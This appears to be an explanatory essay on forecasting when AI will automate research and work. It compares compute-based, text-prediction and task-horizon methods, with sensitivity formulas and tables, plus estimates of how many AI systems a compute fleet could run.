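The millionfold gap is no easier to check. Davidson based it on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, so comparisons with brains still affect Crox's date. Crox's scenarios use gaps from 4.5 to 8 orders of magnitude.

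Crox updated the model's inputs but didn't test whether they predict what AI can do. Researchers could test this by checking his central scenario, in which AI should be able to automate more than 20% of AI research and development by the end of 2026 and about half by the end of 2027. They would need an agreed way to measure those shares. In the model, AI can automate a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, so a survey of what companies already do with AI would miss tasks they could automate but haven't.

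In Crox's aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which now looks wrong. In a 2026 post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that if AI agents had to continue AI research without any people, progress would probably stop within weeks.

The model also treats better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, although their value may depend on scale. It assumes that developers can train and deploy each new system without delay, which probably makes the final stage too fast. It leaves out any political decision to slow AI down.

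### How far does an error move the date?

Suppose a system needs E times as much compute as a forecaster thought, and effective compute grows g-fold each year. The system then arrives later by

log(E) / log(g) years

The table applies the formula to errors in the FLOP/s a model needs. Underestimating this figure 100-fold delays the date by 3.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by 1.9 years at 10.7-fold annual growth. The delay doubles if training compute rises with the square of model size, because a model 100 times as large then needs 10,000 times as much training compute. A 10,000-fold error equals the ratio between the top and bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

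| Error in the model's FLOP/s | Training compute rises | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | In proportion | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 100-fold | With the square | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10,000-fold | In proportion | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10,000-fold | With the square | 14.4 years | 7.8 years |

Cotra's correction to the price of compute contributed little to her 2022 revision. By the same formula, a factor of nearly ten shifts the forecast by about 1.7 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, while her median moved by about ten years.

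An error in the growth rate can matter more, because it changes the time needed for every order of magnitude. The retrospective says Cotra's model had to cover 12 orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, that takes until 2042 at a constant 3.6-fold a year, or until 2032 at 10.7-fold. To get the 2032 date at the slower rate, a forecaster would have to cut the requirement by a factor of about 300,000.

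Growth is unlikely to stay constant, though. In Davidson's original settings, growth in physical compute slows to about 25% a year after 2029, because the model limits the share of the world's computing power that can go to training AI. If better algorithms raised total growth to 1.5-fold a year, a 100-fold error in the requirement would shift the forecast by 11 years. Brain estimates therefore matter most if AI needs more compute than developers can reach before growth slows.

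Crox's results show the effect of uneven growth. At his 2.5-fold growth rate, lowering the requirement 5,000-fold should save 9.3 years by the formula, and it saves about eight in Davidson's model. At his 12-fold rate, the saving is 3.4 years by the formula but about six in the model, probably because faster growth reaches the model's limits sooner.

Crox expects energy supplies to start limiting training runs at about 1e29 physical FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold each year from 2022, his requirement of 2e32 effective FLOP would take about 9e28 physical FLOP in 2029, just below that limit. A requirement 100 times higher would far exceed it. If physical compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving, the 100-fold error would shift the forecast by 4.2 years instead of 1.9.

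Spending on compute has not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. But companies also use compute for experiments and running models, so total spending can rise faster than the size of the largest training run.

### Forecasts without a brain figure

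A forecaster can avoid estimating the brain's compute but still has to decide what level of performance is enough. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, bases its compute requirement on how well language models predict text. As models grow, their prediction error falls towards a minimum set by how unpredictable the text is. The gap between a model's error and that minimum determines how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's.

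If the excess is d nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), each token of human writing gives the judge d nats of evidence on average. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs about

ln(10) / d ≈ 2.3 / d tokens

With an excess prediction error of 0.01, it takes 230 tokens, or a long paragraph, to distinguish a model's writing from a person's. With an excess of 0.0001, it takes 23,000 tokens, about the length of a long scientific paper. Trends in prediction error then give the training compute needed to reach that level. The result is an upper limit, since a model could be useful before its writing is that hard to distinguish. The calculation extends the trend far beyond existing models and assumes that a system that can write papers this convincingly could also do the research.

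METR's task horizons provide another trend. If an AI can do tasks that take an expert h hours, the forecaster thinks it needs to do tasks of H hours, and the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂(H / h) months

Suppose the horizon is one hour, the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching the target takes 11 doublings, or just under four years. Choosing the target is a judgement, much like choosing a brain anchor. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the 80%-reliability horizon he required for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him. At doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months, this shortens the wait by six or seven months.

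The group's dates have moved in both directions. One of its forecasters first put AGI at about 2031, deliberately later than the date the group's models produced. He moved the date to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected errors in its model, and to 2035 by November. In early 2026 the group moved its dates earlier because AI models had improved faster than it expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 had run at 58% to 66% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*. At 65% of that pace, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The group expects the move to take even longer because it thinks growth in training compute and research staff will slow.

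Other forecasters judge current systems more directly. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, according to Planned Obsolescence. By March, she thought her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports a similar revision, from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress.

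Later in 2026, Cotra proposed milestones that don't depend on compute. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress there without people, and "parity" when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when the field would do better without people. For AI research, she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She warned that when a milestone seems only a few years away, a small change in its definition can double or triple the expected wait.

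The main forecasts compare as follows. The dates are medians or central estimates, and they refer to different milestones.

| Forecast | Based on | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain's operations per second | AGI | 2010 |
| Moravec, 1999 | Brain's operations per second | AGI | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | Brain's operations per second | AGI | Late 2020s |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute | Transformative AI | 2052 |
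| Cotra, 2022 | Training compute, with a lower bar | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Training compute, with AI speeding up research | Full automation | 2040 to 2043 |
| Crox, 2025 | Training compute, estimated from 2024 systems | Full automation | About 2030 |
| AI Futures forecaster, January 2026 | Task horizons | AI better than top experts | 2035 |
| Cotra, 2026 | Judgement of current systems | Parity in AI research | About 2030 |

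Moravec's 2010 is the only date that has passed. Kurzweil's date, the late 2020s, is close to several newer forecasts. This is weak support for his method, because he compared ordinary computers with the brain, while those forecasts depend on the growth of AI training and performance. Not all newer methods give early dates. An Epoch AI essay, for example, forecast that full automation of remote work would take about 20 years.

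### A fleet of AI systems

An error in the inference compute estimate more directly affects how many systems can run. That number is the fleet's total FLOP/s divided by the FLOP/s each system needs, so a 100-fold error changes the number 100-fold. The table uses a fleet of 1e21 FLOP/s, equal to 10 million V100s at full speed, and a price of $1 per 1e18 FLOP, roughly Cotra's corrected figure for 2020.

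| FLOP/s per system | Systems running at once | Compute cost per system-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 100 million | $0.04 |
| 1e15 | 1 million | $3.60 |
| 1e17 | 10,000 | $360 |

A system that matched a skilled worker would be cheap at $3.60 an hour, while at $360 companies would probably use it only for their most valuable work. A million systems running nonstop would work as many hours as 4.2 million people on a 40-hour week. Actual prices would be higher if the chips were often idle waiting for data, and lower with newer hardware.

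Memory bandwidth could reduce the number of systems that can run at once. Suppose each 1e15 FLOP/s system is a language model with 5e13 parameters, stored at one byte each, that writes ten tokens a second. If each of the million systems read its own copy of the weights for every token, together they would need 5e20 bytes a second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the memory bandwidth of all AI chips at 7e19 bytes a second in March 2026, a seventh of that. In practice, developers process many conversations together so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. This works less well if each copy of the model has learned different things and changed its weights.

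The size of the fleet also affects forecasts of what happens after AI reaches human level. Cotra expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within a year because AI would effectively increase the number of researchers from thousands to millions. The example fleet could run a million AI researchers if each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, but only 10,000 if each needs 1e17. With only 10,000, that transition could take much longer, even if the first human-level system arrived when she expected.
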